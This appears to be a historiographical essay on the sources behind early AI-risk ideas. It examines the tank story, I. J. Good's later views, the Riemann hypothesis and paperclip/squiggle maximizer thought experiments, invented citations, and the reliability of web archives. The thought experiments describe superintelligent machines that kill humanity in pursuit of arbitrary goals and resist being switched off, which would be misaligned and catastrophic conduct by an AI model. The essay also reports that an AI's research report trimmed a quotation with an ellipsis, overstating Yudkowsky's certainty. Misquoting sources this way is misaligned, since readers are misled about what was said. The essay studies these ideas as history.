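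This is a good explanation, but parts of it are uncertain. Fredkin was describing an event from about fifty years earlier, and his email does not name the speakers. The surviving papers do support Gwern. A 1962 report on the project describes image processing that removes differences in overall brightness, so the system probably could not have made the mistake in the story. The classified reports might settle the matter if someone could get them released.

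The details of each version also help show who copied whom. In Fredkin's and Dreyfus's accounts, the photographs with tanks are the sunny ones. A 1998 web page by Neil Fraser reverses this. In Fraser's version, there are also 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, half of them are kept back for a test, and a suspicious Pentagon tries the network on new pictures. Yudkowsky's 2008 version has all of these details, so he probably got the story from Fraser's page or a related source, such as a 2003 computing textbook with the same details, rather than directly from Dreyfus.

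Fraser wrote that the story might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter", since it illustrates a real problem. That is fair if a writer uses the story only to explain an idea, but its truth matters much more if the writer uses it as evidence that neural networks often fail this way. Gwern argues that if such failures were common and serious, people could describe plenty of real ones instead of repeating a doubtful story from the 1960s. He accepts that biased training data causes problems, but thinks that modern methods make this mistake unlikely and that AI safety writers should use real examples.

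### Did I. J. Good change his mind?

Many people have told the tank story, but no original source for it is known. I. J. Good's later opinion of intelligent machines does have an original source, but readers know it through one person's account.

In 1965 Good began a paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" soon. He went on to say that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the filmmaker James Barrat points out that writers usually leave out that condition. The page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on the website organism.earth omits it too, even though the same site hosts the paper. Without the condition, Good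 sounds much less worried than he was, but any reader can correct the mistake by opening his paper.

Good's later views are much harder to check. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, to interview Good's friends, including Leslie Pendleton, who had started as his assistant and looked after his affairs for about thirty years. She told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but that she would have to look through his papers before she could say more. Barrat's book quotes an unpublished note in which Good says that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" in his 1965 claim about human survival. Good now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

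Barrat's account is good evidence that Good became more pessimistic. Pendleton mentioned the change before she went back to the papers, so the evidence does not rest only on Barrat's reading of the note. But she may have remembered the change because she had once read the note, so the two sources are not independent. Barrat also wrote his book to warn people about AI, which gave him a reason to play up a dramatic reversal by the man who introduced the idea.

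Seeing the whole note would help a reader judge its tone. Good enjoyed jokes. His car's number plate was 007 IJG, and he had a "quarter-baked idea" that God sends more coincidences to people who doubt Her existence. Swapping "survival" for "extinction" could have been partly a joke too, though the remark about international competition suggests he was serious.

The note also refers to Good in the third person, so a sentence copied from it can look like Barrat's opinion instead of Good's. The best way to cite it is as an unpublished note by Good, quoted by Barrat. Rekdal considers such second-hand references legitimate when a writer cannot get the original. Someone who cites only Good's 1965 paper for the prediction of extinction sends readers to a text that opens with the opposite claim.

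### Which Minsky text describes the Riemann hypothesis disaster?

*Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, and turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. According to the entry, the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in a slightly different form. But the entry names no text by Minsky, and it refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for a fuller discussion. Nobody seems to have identified a text in which Minsky presents the idea.

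One possible source is Minsky's afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. A post by Muehlhauser, of which Longterm Wiki has a saved copy, dates the afterword to 1983 and quotes it to show that Minsky had been thinking about AI risk since at least the 1980s. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, also cites a "Minsky 1984", which may be the same text. The citation appears in an entry on machines whose rules have terrible unintended consequences, such as the robots in a 1947 story that protect people by controlling every part of their lives. This is the same general problem that the mathematics example illustrates, but not the example itself. Crediting the afterword with that example would require finding the passage.

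The closest evidence is Yudkowsky's October 2000 message, which paraphrases Minsky's remark about a machine told to solve the Goldbach conjecture. Yudkowsky finished *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, so he may well have adapted the example himself, and the wiki entry may have taken it from there.

The change of mathematical problem matters little, but the machine's reason for killing people has changed too. In Yudkowsky's message, it kills them to stop them from interfering with its work, while in the wiki entry they die because it uses all the matter around them to build computers. These are separate arguments for why an AI with a harmless goal might be dangerous, and writers still disagree on a similar question about the paperclip maximizer. The message supports crediting Minsky with the interference argument, as a spoken remark reported by someone else. It does not show that he made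 the resource argument, although a loose paraphrase could have left that out.

If several websites all copied the same credit from the wiki entry, their agreement would not make the credit more reliable. Summaries of the field's history often depend on one another in this way. For example, pedrochaves notes in *History of AI Risk Thought* that the article is based on Muehlhauser's series.

### Citing views that an author has dropped

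Yudkowsky's early essays are still easy to find, but a reader who finds one in a mailing list archive or on a mirror site may never see the notice on his website disowning everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier.

A notice on the essay itself is more useful, but an older copy may lack it. *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) argues that superintelligent beings need never run out of enjoyable problems to solve. At the top, Yudkowsky says that a series of posts on LessWrong has made the page obsolete. He must have added this in 2009 or later, because LessWrong did not exist before then. A copy archived in 2005 would have the same argument without the notice. The essay's date also puts it just outside the general disclaimer on his website.

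Even someone who sees the notice cannot tell which parts of the essay Yudkowsky now rejects. "Obsolete" could mean he thinks the argument was wrong, or only that he has since explained it better. The essay also recommends *Creating Friendly AI* for background, so a reader who follows the link reaches another text that Yudkowsky considers obsolete.

Suppose a writer in 2026 cites the 1996 announcement for the sentence "Yudkowsky argues that humanity should reach the singularity as fast as possible." The announcement shows that he held this view, but the present tense makes the sentence false. "In 1996 Yudkowsky argued" would be accurate, and adding that he later rejected the view would keep readers from thinking he still holds it. A fact-checker who opened only the announcement would probably approve all three versions.

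Critics can reasonably reply that an author's old opinions remain part of their record, since otherwise anyone could have an excellent record by disowning their mistakes. Many readers cannot assess arguments about future AI for themselves, so they have to rely partly on how good someone's judgement has been. Yudkowsky once wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and later became one of the best-known people warning about it. By his own later standards, he had been badly wrong about a very important question.

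This reply justifies citing the early essays but does not settle how much weight they deserve. Yudkowsky was a teenager in 1996, and he later abandoned a position he had promoted in public, which is also evidence about his judgement. The essays are most relevant if a critic thinks they show a habit, such as overconfidence, that continues in his recent work. They are weak evidence about whether his current arguments are correct.

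A critic who wants to use the essays fairly needs to know when Yudkowsky wrote each one and when he changed his mind. Without the second date, a mistaken view he held for five years could look like one he held for twenty-five. If the essays were lost altogether, critics could no longer show what he used to believe, and readers would have only his own description of it.

### References to works that never existed

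Some citations can't be traced because the source never existed. This problem is older than language models. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* begins with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, that the sources cited in medical writing were "occasionally even imaginary". But language models can produce a convincing fake reference in seconds, and researchers have started to measure how many end up in published work.

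Measurements of how many citations are untraceable can be badly wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any real document. A reader's question led him to check his method, and in November he withdrew the figure and published a second version of the paper. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports 13 invented references among the 9,012 he could check, or 0.14 percent.

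Most of the false alarms came from how his software read the PDF files. It often dropped the space after a DOI, which joined the DOI to the next words, and then reported that the DOI did not work. It also wrongly extracted pieces of tables and captions as references. Of the 939 citations it flagged, 652 led to the correct work, and none was invented. The software also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13 invented citations.

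For the second version, İlter took the references from the files used to produce the papers' PDFs. He searched several databases and recorded a failed search as "not checked" instead of "not found". He then reviewed the 326 references still in doubt, using Anthropic's AI model Claude. Nobody else independently checked his verdicts. Even if all four references he could not resolve were invented, the rate of invented references would be only 0.19 percent.

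Nine of the 13 invented references combined parts of real publications, and İlter calls these "chimeric." ContrastiveMix is a real paper by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching for information across languages, but one survey cites a paper of that name by Lin, Chen and Liu about understanding speech. Another survey cites the well-known paper "Self-Refine" with its correct identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checked only the identifier would have accepted it. İlter's automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine. He cannot prove that language models wrote these references, although the same invented co-authors appear in more than one of them.

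The low rate is reassuring about recent survey papers, but it does not cover the sources that matter most for the history of AI risk. İlter did not try to verify web pages, software and similar material, which made up about 340 of the 9,281 references. He also studied papers with unusually good records, since most academic publications are listed in at least one database. There is no comparable database of blog posts or mailing-list messages.

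This is where link rot makes invented references harder to catch. A DOI that fails is suspicious because DOIs usually work. A failed link to an old personal page is completely normal. If a share f of the references are invented and all of those fail, while a share d of the genuine ones fail too, then the share of failed links that are inventions is

f / (f + (1 − f) × d)

If 1 percent of references are invented and 1 percent of genuine links fail, about half of the failed links belong to invented references, and each is worth investigating. If 30 percent of genuine links fail, which is realistic for older web pages, only about 3 percent of the failed links belong to invented references. Among 1,000 references, a checker would have 10 invented ones mixed in with 297 genuine ones whose links had died.

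Looking for archived copies only partly solves the problem. If the Wayback Machine has half of the dead genuine pages, 149 genuine references will still be untraceable, along with the 10 invented ones. Only about 6 percent of these untraceable references would be invented, so accusing someone of making up a source on this evidence would usually be wrong.

When a link is dead, a complete archive can help show whether the cited message existed. A reader looking for an SL4 message from 2003 can search a mirror of the list by author, date and subject. If the mirror is complete for that month and has no such message, the reference is probably wrong or invented. Readers can't check an Extropians message from 1994 this way, because the first five years of that list are still unpublished.

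## Who introduced the paperclip maximizer, and what was it meant to show?

Old mailing-list messages are also the main evidence for the origin of the paperclip maximizer, probably the best-known thought experiment about AI risk. It describes a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine destroys humanity without malice, because it can use the atoms in people's bodies and because people might try to stop it.

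Some writers credit the paperclip maximizer to Bostrom and others to Yudkowsky. They also disagree about its lesson, since Yudkowsky says the popular version distorts what he meant.

### How does a machine come to want paperclips?

According to the LessWrong Wiki, a paperclip maximizer always chooses the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, it scores each possible future by adding up how long every paperclip lasts:

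U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here t₁ is the number of seconds the first paperclip exists, t₂ the number for the second, and so on. A million paperclips that last a year are worth as much as one that lasts a million years. Only paperclips add to the score, so human survival matters only if it affects how many paperclips exist or how long they last.

Bostrom argues that such an intelligent machine would keep its goal, although many people expect it to notice how pointless the goal is and choose a better one. If a machine's top goal is X, and changing that goal to Y would make X less likely, then the change is a mistake by the machine's own standards.

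Yudkowsky made a related argument in a podcast interview, which MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). He imagined a visitor from another dimension offering humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would work out how to make enormous numbers of them without forgetting to grow food or do science along the way. He thinks a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well.

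The paperclip maximizer applies the orthogonality thesis to an extreme case, a brilliant machine with a pointless goal. It also illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same things, such as energy and protection from being switched off. According to the old LessWrong Wiki entry, paperclips suit both purposes because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal has little emotional weight. A machine that killed everyone to eliminate cancer would make the same point, but the value of curing cancer might distract readers.

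The dispute over the lesson is about how the machine gets its goal. In an outer alignment failure, people specify the wrong goal. For example, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does. In an inner alignment failure, training produces a goal that nobody specified. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution, which favoured people who spread their genes but produced people who have hundreds of other goals and rarely care how many copies of their genes exist.

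More careful instructions might prevent an outer failure but would not prevent an inner one, in which the machine ends up pursuing a different goal from the one its instructions describe.

### What survives from 2003 and earlier?

Years before either is known to have mentioned paperclips, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether superintelligent beings would be moral. In December 1998, Yudkowsky suggested on the Extropians list that if something was the moral thing to do, people could rely on superintelligent beings to recognise it. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", and Yudkowsky (1998) quoted this in his answer. Bostrom therefore didn't need to get the idea behind the paperclip maximizer from Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky could have been his source for the paperclip example.

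The earliest known mention of paperclips is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. Explaining why hostile AIs disturbed him, he wrote that he did not expect them to have any of the qualities under discussion, apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He used the example without introducing it or saying where it came from. Elsewhere in the thread he mentioned AIXI-tl, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an AI, as a system that could be extremely effective and permanently hostile without being conscious.

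Bostrom's conference paper followed that summer. It first uses paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal. Later, Bostrom imagines well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Much of the detailed chronology comes from a report by Anthropic's language model Claude, which a LessWrong user asked to investigate the dates. According to Claude, the conference took place in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The Wayback Machine's 29 July capture of Bostrom's homepage does not list the paper, but the 5 August capture does. The paper's own page has a 6 August capture, and Claude reported that its captures from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 are identical.

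These dates match Bostrom's website, which lists the conference volume's year as 2003 and the page numbers as 12 to 17. But the text on the website is labelled "slightly revised", so Bostrom could have added the paperclips after the conference. The older copy of his paper, which still has the old web addresses and a typing error he later corrected, contains both paperclip passages in the same words, so they are not a recent addition. Only the printed volume would show what the conference published.

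### Does an earlier message settle who thought of it?

Yudkowsky's message is almost five months older than the first capture of Bostrom's paper. That gap doesn't settle who introduced the paperclip maximizer, because the message dates from the day Yudkowsky wrote it and the capture from the week Bostrom put his finished paper online. Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, and organisers usually want papers months in advance.

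Bostrom dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, which may narrow the period. If that was the year he read it, he completed his references between January and July. Yudkowsky's message falls within that period, so Bostrom could have written his sentence about paperclips before or after the message.

Bostrom cites Yudkowsky for the idea of friendliness and for the AI-box experiments but credits nobody for the paperclips. This is some evidence that he thought of the example as his own, since he was willing to credit Yudkowsky. It is not strong evidence, because writers rarely give a source for a passing illustration, and Bostrom called the paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas.

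At first, the LessWrong user who consulted Claude thought Bostrom was the more likely source, because Yudkowsky had mentioned the paperclips without explanation and so might have been alluding to Bostrom's paper. But the paper was not yet on Bostrom's website in March, so Yudkowsky would have had to see a draft or hear about it. He also had no need to explain the example, since anyone can see that making infinite paperclips is a pointless goal.

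Claude suggested instead that the two men might have invented the example independently, because they used it to teach different lessons. This argument relies on the lesson that Yudkowsky described in 2018. The texts from 2003 are much more alike. Both are about a very intelligent machine devoted to "manufacturing" paperclips, and the two men had known each other's work for years. It seems more likely that one got the example from the other, or both from the same conversation, than that they chose the same object by chance. Coincidence is still possible, because a paperclip is an obvious example of a cheap and trivial product.

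Their later contacts don't show who introduced the example. Bostrom was a guest in SL4's chat room on 18 September 2003, about six weeks after his paper went online, but both men had already used the example by then.

### How thorough were the searches?

In the 2018 interview, Harris asked whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom. Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," then added, "It could still be Bostrom." He said that somebody had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly started, and that if it did start there, he was the first to say "paperclips".

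Claude's report quotes this answer but replaces "It could still be Bostrom" with an ellipsis. It then lists the interview in its timeline as when Yudkowsky claimed priority. Readers who saw only the report would think he was more certain than he was.

In February 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he thought was probably on Extropians or SL4. He remembered writing about an AI whose makers had lost control of its goals, so that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips became the most efficient way to satisfy those goals. The March 2003 message does not match this description. Either he had written a fuller version elsewhere, or he was remembering the example together with an explanation he worked out later. The reward is also odd if the earlier search had found the message. Perhaps that search turned up only the March message, or he had lost track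 of what it found.

Claude reported finding no public sign that anyone had claimed the reward. It also searched both archives and found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. However, it wrongly dated the earliest discussion on SL4 to June 2004. Yudkowsky discussed a mind that wants only paperclips on 15 February 2004, in a thread called "Ethics was In defense of physics". He used the word several times, so a complete text search would have found the message.

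If Claude's search missed a message from 2004, it could also have missed one from 2002. Suppose that before the search there was an even chance that an earlier message existed in the archives. If the search would have found such a message 90 percent of the time, then finding nothing reduces the chance to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.09

or 9 percent. If the search would have found it only half the time, the chance is still 33 percent. Nobody knows how reliable the search was, but the SL4 error is a reason to prefer the higher figure.

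*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* links to a download of the raw data, so a better search would not be difficult. It should include "paper clip" as well as "paperclip", because Keith Henson, whom Yudkowsky was answering in the February 2004 thread, wrote it as two words. It could also include phrases such as "tiny molecules", in case Yudkowsky described the idea before he settled on paperclips. The unpublished early years of Extropians probably matter little here, since they ended in 1996.

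### Did the meaning change?

In the interview, Yudkowsky said he had been responding to somebody who asked what right people have to constrain minds smarter than their own, since whatever those minds create will be worthwhile. He sympathised with the sentiment, but answered that an AI might end up with an effectively random goal, best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. The paperclip stood for something worthless even to someone with a very broad view of what could have value.

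He thinks retellings turned the story into one about an AI that runs a paperclip factory. He dislikes this version because he expects the first general AI to come from a research lab, whose staff would not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He thinks the real danger is that nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal and make it keep it. In a December 2018 tweet, he again described the original idea as an "utter alignment failure".

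The surviving texts give different accounts of the machine:

| Text | How the machine gets its goal | What it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Extropians message, March 2003 | Not explained | An infinite number of paperclips |
| Bostrom's paper, 2003 | Programmers make a mistake in designing its goals | Paperclips, and factories to make them |
| Yudkowsky's SL4 message, February 2004 | Somebody builds it to want paperclips | Paperclips |
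| Yudkowsky's interview, in the MIRI transcript, 2018 | Its makers fail to control which goal it ends up with | Tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips |

The March 2003 message supports part of Yudkowsky's recollection. He seems to have been answering someone who hoped that even a hostile AI would have admirable qualities, and he chose paperclips because they would leave nothing to admire. But he did not mention molecules, a random goal, or developers who tried to specify something else. The message is too short to show whether he had an inner alignment failure in mind.

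The SL4 message from 2004 fits the popular version better. Yudkowsky warned there that people who want anything besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which assumes that the builder chooses the goal. But the thread was about whether distant copies of a mind could keep the same goal, and he may have been using paperclips only as a convenient example.

Yudkowsky was still using ordinary paperclips in 2016, when he sent the economist Bryan Caplan a list of statements about AI and asked which ones Caplan denied. The statement on instrumental convergence, as quoted in Caplan (2016), describes a paperclip maximizer that does not hate people but could use their atoms to make paperclips. That argument does not depend on how the machine got its goal.

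Bostrom never wrote that anyone asked for paperclips. His paper is often read as describing an outer failure because the programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, but that mistake could have been either to specify the wrong goal or to design a system that ended up with a goal nobody had chosen. Later discussions distinguish outer from inner failures more clearly than any known text about paperclips from 2003. Neither 2003 text mentions an AI put in charge of a paperclip factory.

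The popular version, in which somebody programs an AI to make paperclips, was circulating by the early 2010s. In a blog post with comments from May 2012, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson connected this version with Yudkowsky, who would later call it a distortion.

### From paperclips to squiggles

The old LessWrong Wiki entry stated that the paperclip maximizer was "First described by Bostrom (2003)". After volunteers merged that entry into LessWrong's newer system, the editor Raymond Arnold changed the attribution twice. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows the revisions.

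Arnold first wrote, without citing a source, that the idea came up in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003. In a second, smaller edit, he changed this to say that Yudkowsky had first mentioned it on the Extropians list. The new claim is easier to check, but it leaves out the possibility that the two men developed the example together.

The first of these edits also renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer", which fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes. Arnold added a historical note that at first presented inner alignment failure as the originally intended lesson. His second edit attributed this claim to Yudkowsky with the words "Yudkowsky has since stated". The new wording is more accurate because the evidence for the intention is Yudkowsky's later account.

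The *Squiggle Maximizer* entry still had problems after its last revision on 5 April 2023. GreaterWrong's copy says that Yudkowsky first mentioned, on the Extropians list, a machine that makes molecular squiggles, although the known message is about paperclips. The entry also quotes Bostrom on turning Earth and space into paperclip factories, but no longer names him in the sentence about the idea's origin. Below the text is a list of related posts, including "Extraterrestrial paperclip maximizers" from 2010, that discussed paperclips long before the new name appeared.

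There is a reasonable case for the new name. Someone who hears about the paperclip factory may conclude that the danger comes from careless instructions, and that a sensible company could avoid it by asking for something better. "Squiggle" makes this reading less likely because nobody would ask for squiggles. It also draws attention to the problem Yudkowsky considers harder, getting an AI to have the intended goal at all.

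A commenter on LessWrong objected to renaming the "paperclip maximizer" page "squiggle maximizer", writing that "epistemically this makes no sense" because the two names refer to different ideas with different implications. The commenter accepted that the new name might help more people hear about squiggles. Another LessWrong reader defended the paperclip maximizer as a good story for beginners. This reader saw the squiggle maximizer as a theory of what an AI would actually do after killing everyone, and asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles were more likely than paperclips or anything else.

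The objection is right about the history. Even if Yudkowsky had squiggles in mind from the start, most people who discussed paperclip maximizers did not, and a reader of their posts needs to know what they meant. Renaming the idea also makes a disagreement about its meaning look like a simple correction. A separate entry for squiggles would have explained Yudkowsky's point without this problem.

LessWrong now has a second entry, called "Paperclip maximizer" and last updated in October 2025, which lists Yudkowsky among its editors and links to the squiggle entry. It probably came from the Arbital import, since the old wiki linked to an Arbital page with the same title. The example is back under its familiar name, but anyone following an old link should check which entry it leads to.

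### How should writers credit the example?

Writers can safely credit Yudkowsky with the earliest known mention of the paperclip maximizer, in March 2003, and Bostrom with the earliest known paper to develop the example, later that year. The evidence does not show that either of them invented it. The two versions probably have a common origin, but this has not been established.

Writers should date the inner alignment lesson to 2018 unless an earlier text turns up. They could say that Yudkowsky "said in 2018 that he had meant" a failure to control an AI's goals. This reports his account fairly without implying that he is known to have written it in 2003.

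A draft of Bostrom's paper from before 11 March 2003 would make his the earliest known use, and one might survive in his files or in emails to the conference organisers. An earlier message by Yudkowsky would strengthen his claim to the example, but it would confirm his account of what it meant only if it described an AI whose makers had lost control of its goals. If the idea began in a conversation, these documents might show only who wrote it down first.

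## What does an archived copy prove?

The dating of Bostrom's 2003 paper relies on two captures of his homepage taken a week apart, one without the paper and one with it. That argument works only if the Wayback Machine shows each page as it was on the stated date. It usually does for plain text, but it can rebuild a news page with material from different months, and readers may not notice.

### How does an archive store and rebuild a page?

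A web archive collects pages with a crawler, a program that requests an address, stores the server's response and the time, and then follows the links it finds. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) explains that search engines crawl pages in much the same way, but they replace the old copy of a page with the new one, while an archive keeps both.

The crawler first stores the page's HTML, a file that usually contains the text and the addresses of the page's images, style sheets and scripts. It adds those addresses to a long queue, so it may fetch an image days or months after the page itself, and it never fetches some of the files.

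When someone opens a capture, the archive reassembles the page. It rarely has every part from the same moment, so for each part it uses the copy closest in time, whether earlier or later. The date on the screen applies only to the HTML. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) compares this to a library book whose photographs are missing until a reader opens it.

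A newer kind of crawler opens the page in a real browser and saves everything the browser loads. This keeps the page's parts together but is much slower. In 2023 the Internet Archive used it for pages that people asked to save through "Save Page Now", but made most of its other captures with the older kind.

### What a capture supports

A capture is good evidence that a server sent a certain text from a certain address at a certain time. The Internet Archive has no stake in most arguments about who said something first, and authors cannot normally edit its copies.

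An archived copy shows what the server sent to the crawler, which may differ from what other visitors saw. CNN, for example, typically redirected visitors outside the United States, including foreign web archives, to its international edition.

An archived copy proves that the text existed by the capture date, but not when it was written. If a capture from 2005 shows an essay headed "1999", the essay existed by 2005, but the 1999 date rests on the author's word. The date on the page may also be when the text first appeared on another site, as with the posts LessWrong imported from Overcoming Bias. A capture doesn't prove who wrote the essay either, only that whoever controlled the address published it under the name shown.

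Many servers send a "Last-Modified" date, which is when the file last changed and can help narrow down the date of the text. If the 2005 capture has a Last-Modified date in 2001, the essay probably had not changed for four years. The date will be wrong if the server's clock was wrong, and moving a file to a new server can reset it. Pages that software generates on request usually have no such date.

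Two captures can show roughly when a page changed. If a capture of "Singularity Fun Theory" from March 2010 lacked Yudkowsky's note calling the page obsolete, and one from June had it, he must have added the note between those dates. Captures from the months between would narrow the period. But they would date only the note, and he could have changed his mind long before writing it. Two identical captures don't prove that the page stayed the same between them, because someone could have edited it and then changed it back.

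A lack of captures proves very little. More than a quarter of the addresses in the Pew sample had no copy in the Wayback Machine, though those pages certainly existed. A crawler may also have reached a page years after it went online, or the text may have first appeared at another address, as *Creating Friendly AI* did. Absence means more when the text is also missing from frequent captures of a page that should have mentioned it, such as an author's list of publications.

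### Pages with parts from different years

Ainsworth and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast that the Wayback Machine captured on 9 December 2004. The page had 128 other parts, of which 34 were missing from the archive. The archive had saved the oldest of the rest almost two months before the page and the newest about eight years after it. The archived copy showed a satellite image of clear skies, from nine months later, next to icons for rain and cloud. In the researchers' data, gaps of weeks or months between the captures of a page's parts were common, and a few exceeded ten years.

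A part saved later is not necessarily wrong, because a logo may stay the same for a decade. Suppose the archive captured the page at time T₀ and an image at a later time T, and the image's Last-Modified date is L. The image belongs on the page if

L ≤ T₀ < T

So an image saved in 2011 would be right for the 2004 forecast if it was last changed in 2003, but not if it was last changed in 2006.

Wrong images in an archived page usually matter little, but the same fault can affect text. In April 2015 CNN began using scripts to load most of its homepage content, including stories, from separate files. The crawler saved the page and those files at different times. Weigle and colleagues found almost 15,000 captures, from April 2015 to July 2016, in which the stories below the main one dated from more than two days before or after the page. The largest gap was 90 days.

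The main story on an archived CNN homepage could also be from the wrong date. In a sample of 600 captures from September 2015 to July 2016, 45 had the same headline, "Fear is not strength", from the Democratic convention in July 2016. Someone who trusted the date on the earliest of these captures would think CNN had reported a speech ten months before it happened. The mistake is hard to spot because CNN did not prominently display the date on its homepage.

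Mixed capture dates within a page matter less for the early AI risk record than for news. On an SL4 message page or a simple personal essay, the text is in the HTML, so it was all captured at the same time, even if the background image was not. The exceptions are sites that used frames, which load the main text as a separate page, and newer sites that rely on scripts to load posts or comments.

A reader can check the original HTML, as Weigle and colleagues did, by adding "id_" after the date in a capture's address, which turns off the rebuilding. The Wayback Machine can also list the capture times of a page's parts, under "About this capture". Browser-based crawling largely prevents the problem in new captures, but it cannot recover stories that the crawler failed to save in 2015.

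Other captures have obvious gaps. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (Garg, Jayanetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a Portuguese radio station's page from August 2010 that is missing so many images, scripts and style sheets that it does not display properly. When a reader opens a page like this, the Wayback Machine tries to fetch the missing files from the live web, so an old page can gain new parts while someone is reading it. In this case the files had disappeared from the live web too.

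### Can someone change an archived page?

An archive creates a security risk when it fills gaps in a saved page from the live web. Suppose an old page uses a script from a domain that has since expired, and the archive never saved the script. A stranger could register the domain and put a new script at the same address. If the archived page loaded and ran the new script, it could change the words the reader sees, even though the stored HTML remained the same.

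Garg and colleagues cite work by Lerner and others that found several vulnerabilities specific to the Wayback Machine. It is unclear how many the Internet Archive has fixed. A claim that depends on exact wording is worth checking against the stored HTML, which this kind of attack would not change.

An archive's owner can alter the stored copies, and there is good evidence that this happened at archive.today, a popular service unrelated to the Internet Archive. In January 2026, during a dispute between its owner and the blogger Jani Patokallio, the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood Patokallio's small blog with requests. The attack began on about 11 January, according to a post by Patokallio quoted in Pixel Envy's *Wikipedia Deprecates Archive.today After Its Owner Seemingly Launched a Targeted DDoS Campaign*.

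On 7 February, editors of the English Wikipedia, which had almost 700,000 links to archive.today, began discussing what to do. Many were reluctant to remove the links because some sources had no other archived copy. On 18 February, evidence emerged that the site's owner had altered some captures to replace one of the owner's aliases with Patokallio's name. Two days later the editors agreed to stop using the site and remove the links, as Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*. The French Wikipedia also blocked the site.

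One editor objected that this was a single case in unusual circumstances and did not show that the owner tampered with captures in general. That is true, and most of the site's captures are probably accurate. But readers cannot tell which ones the owner has changed unless they find another copy. Another editor said they had posted archived links to the altered pages in the discussion so that others could see the evidence.

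Archive.today is also unusually fragile. Its creator said in 2021 that it was "doomed to die at any moment". TechRadar's *Wikipedia blacklists Archive.today after alleged DDoS attack* mentions a reported subpoena to a domain registrar for information about who runs the site. A historian can still use an Archive.today capture as a lead, but should look for the same text elsewhere before relying on it.

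### How archives lose pages

Archives never capture some pages. Sawood Alam of the Internet Archive says the obstacles include login walls, paywalls, bot blocking, heavy use of scripts and crawlers not finding a page in time. Private forums and members-only mailing lists are therefore unlikely to be in the Wayback Machine unless somebody made them public.

Site owners can also keep the crawler out, or ask the Internet Archive to exclude their site. An exclusion can hide captures that readers could once see. A search for the Des Moines Register, an American newspaper, returns a message that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine". The message does not show whether the archive still has the old copies. Volunteers maintain Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*, which can help a historian tell an excluded site from one the crawler missed.

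Since 2025 many publishers have restricted the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will use it to get their articles without paying. USA Today Co., the largest newspaper group in the United States, disallowed two of the Archive's crawlers on its sites that year. Reddit also announced a block, and at the end of the year the New York Times added one of the crawlers to its robots.txt file. The Times also began "hard blocking" the crawlers instead of relying on them to follow the file.

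Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, reported in January 2026 that 241 news sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. USA Today Co. owned 87 percent of those sites, so only about 30 belonged to anyone else.

By May, Nieman Lab had counted more than 340 local news sites that limited the Archive's access. heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that some European media had joined them. The January figure covered news sites in general and the May figure covered local ones, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how fast the practice spread.

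The Guardian still lets the Archive's crawler in, but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface and out of the tool that lets programs request captures in bulk. Its homepages and topic pages remain available. This is much better for future historians than the Times's approach, because the Archive may hold copies that it could release later.

Sites have different reasons for blocking the Internet Archive. A Times spokesperson said the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies, without permission. Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic, was also worried about the many smaller firms building AI products. The Baltimore Banner worried that chatbots would cite its work improperly, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026). Reddit sells its content to AI companies, so a free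 copy elsewhere could cost it money.

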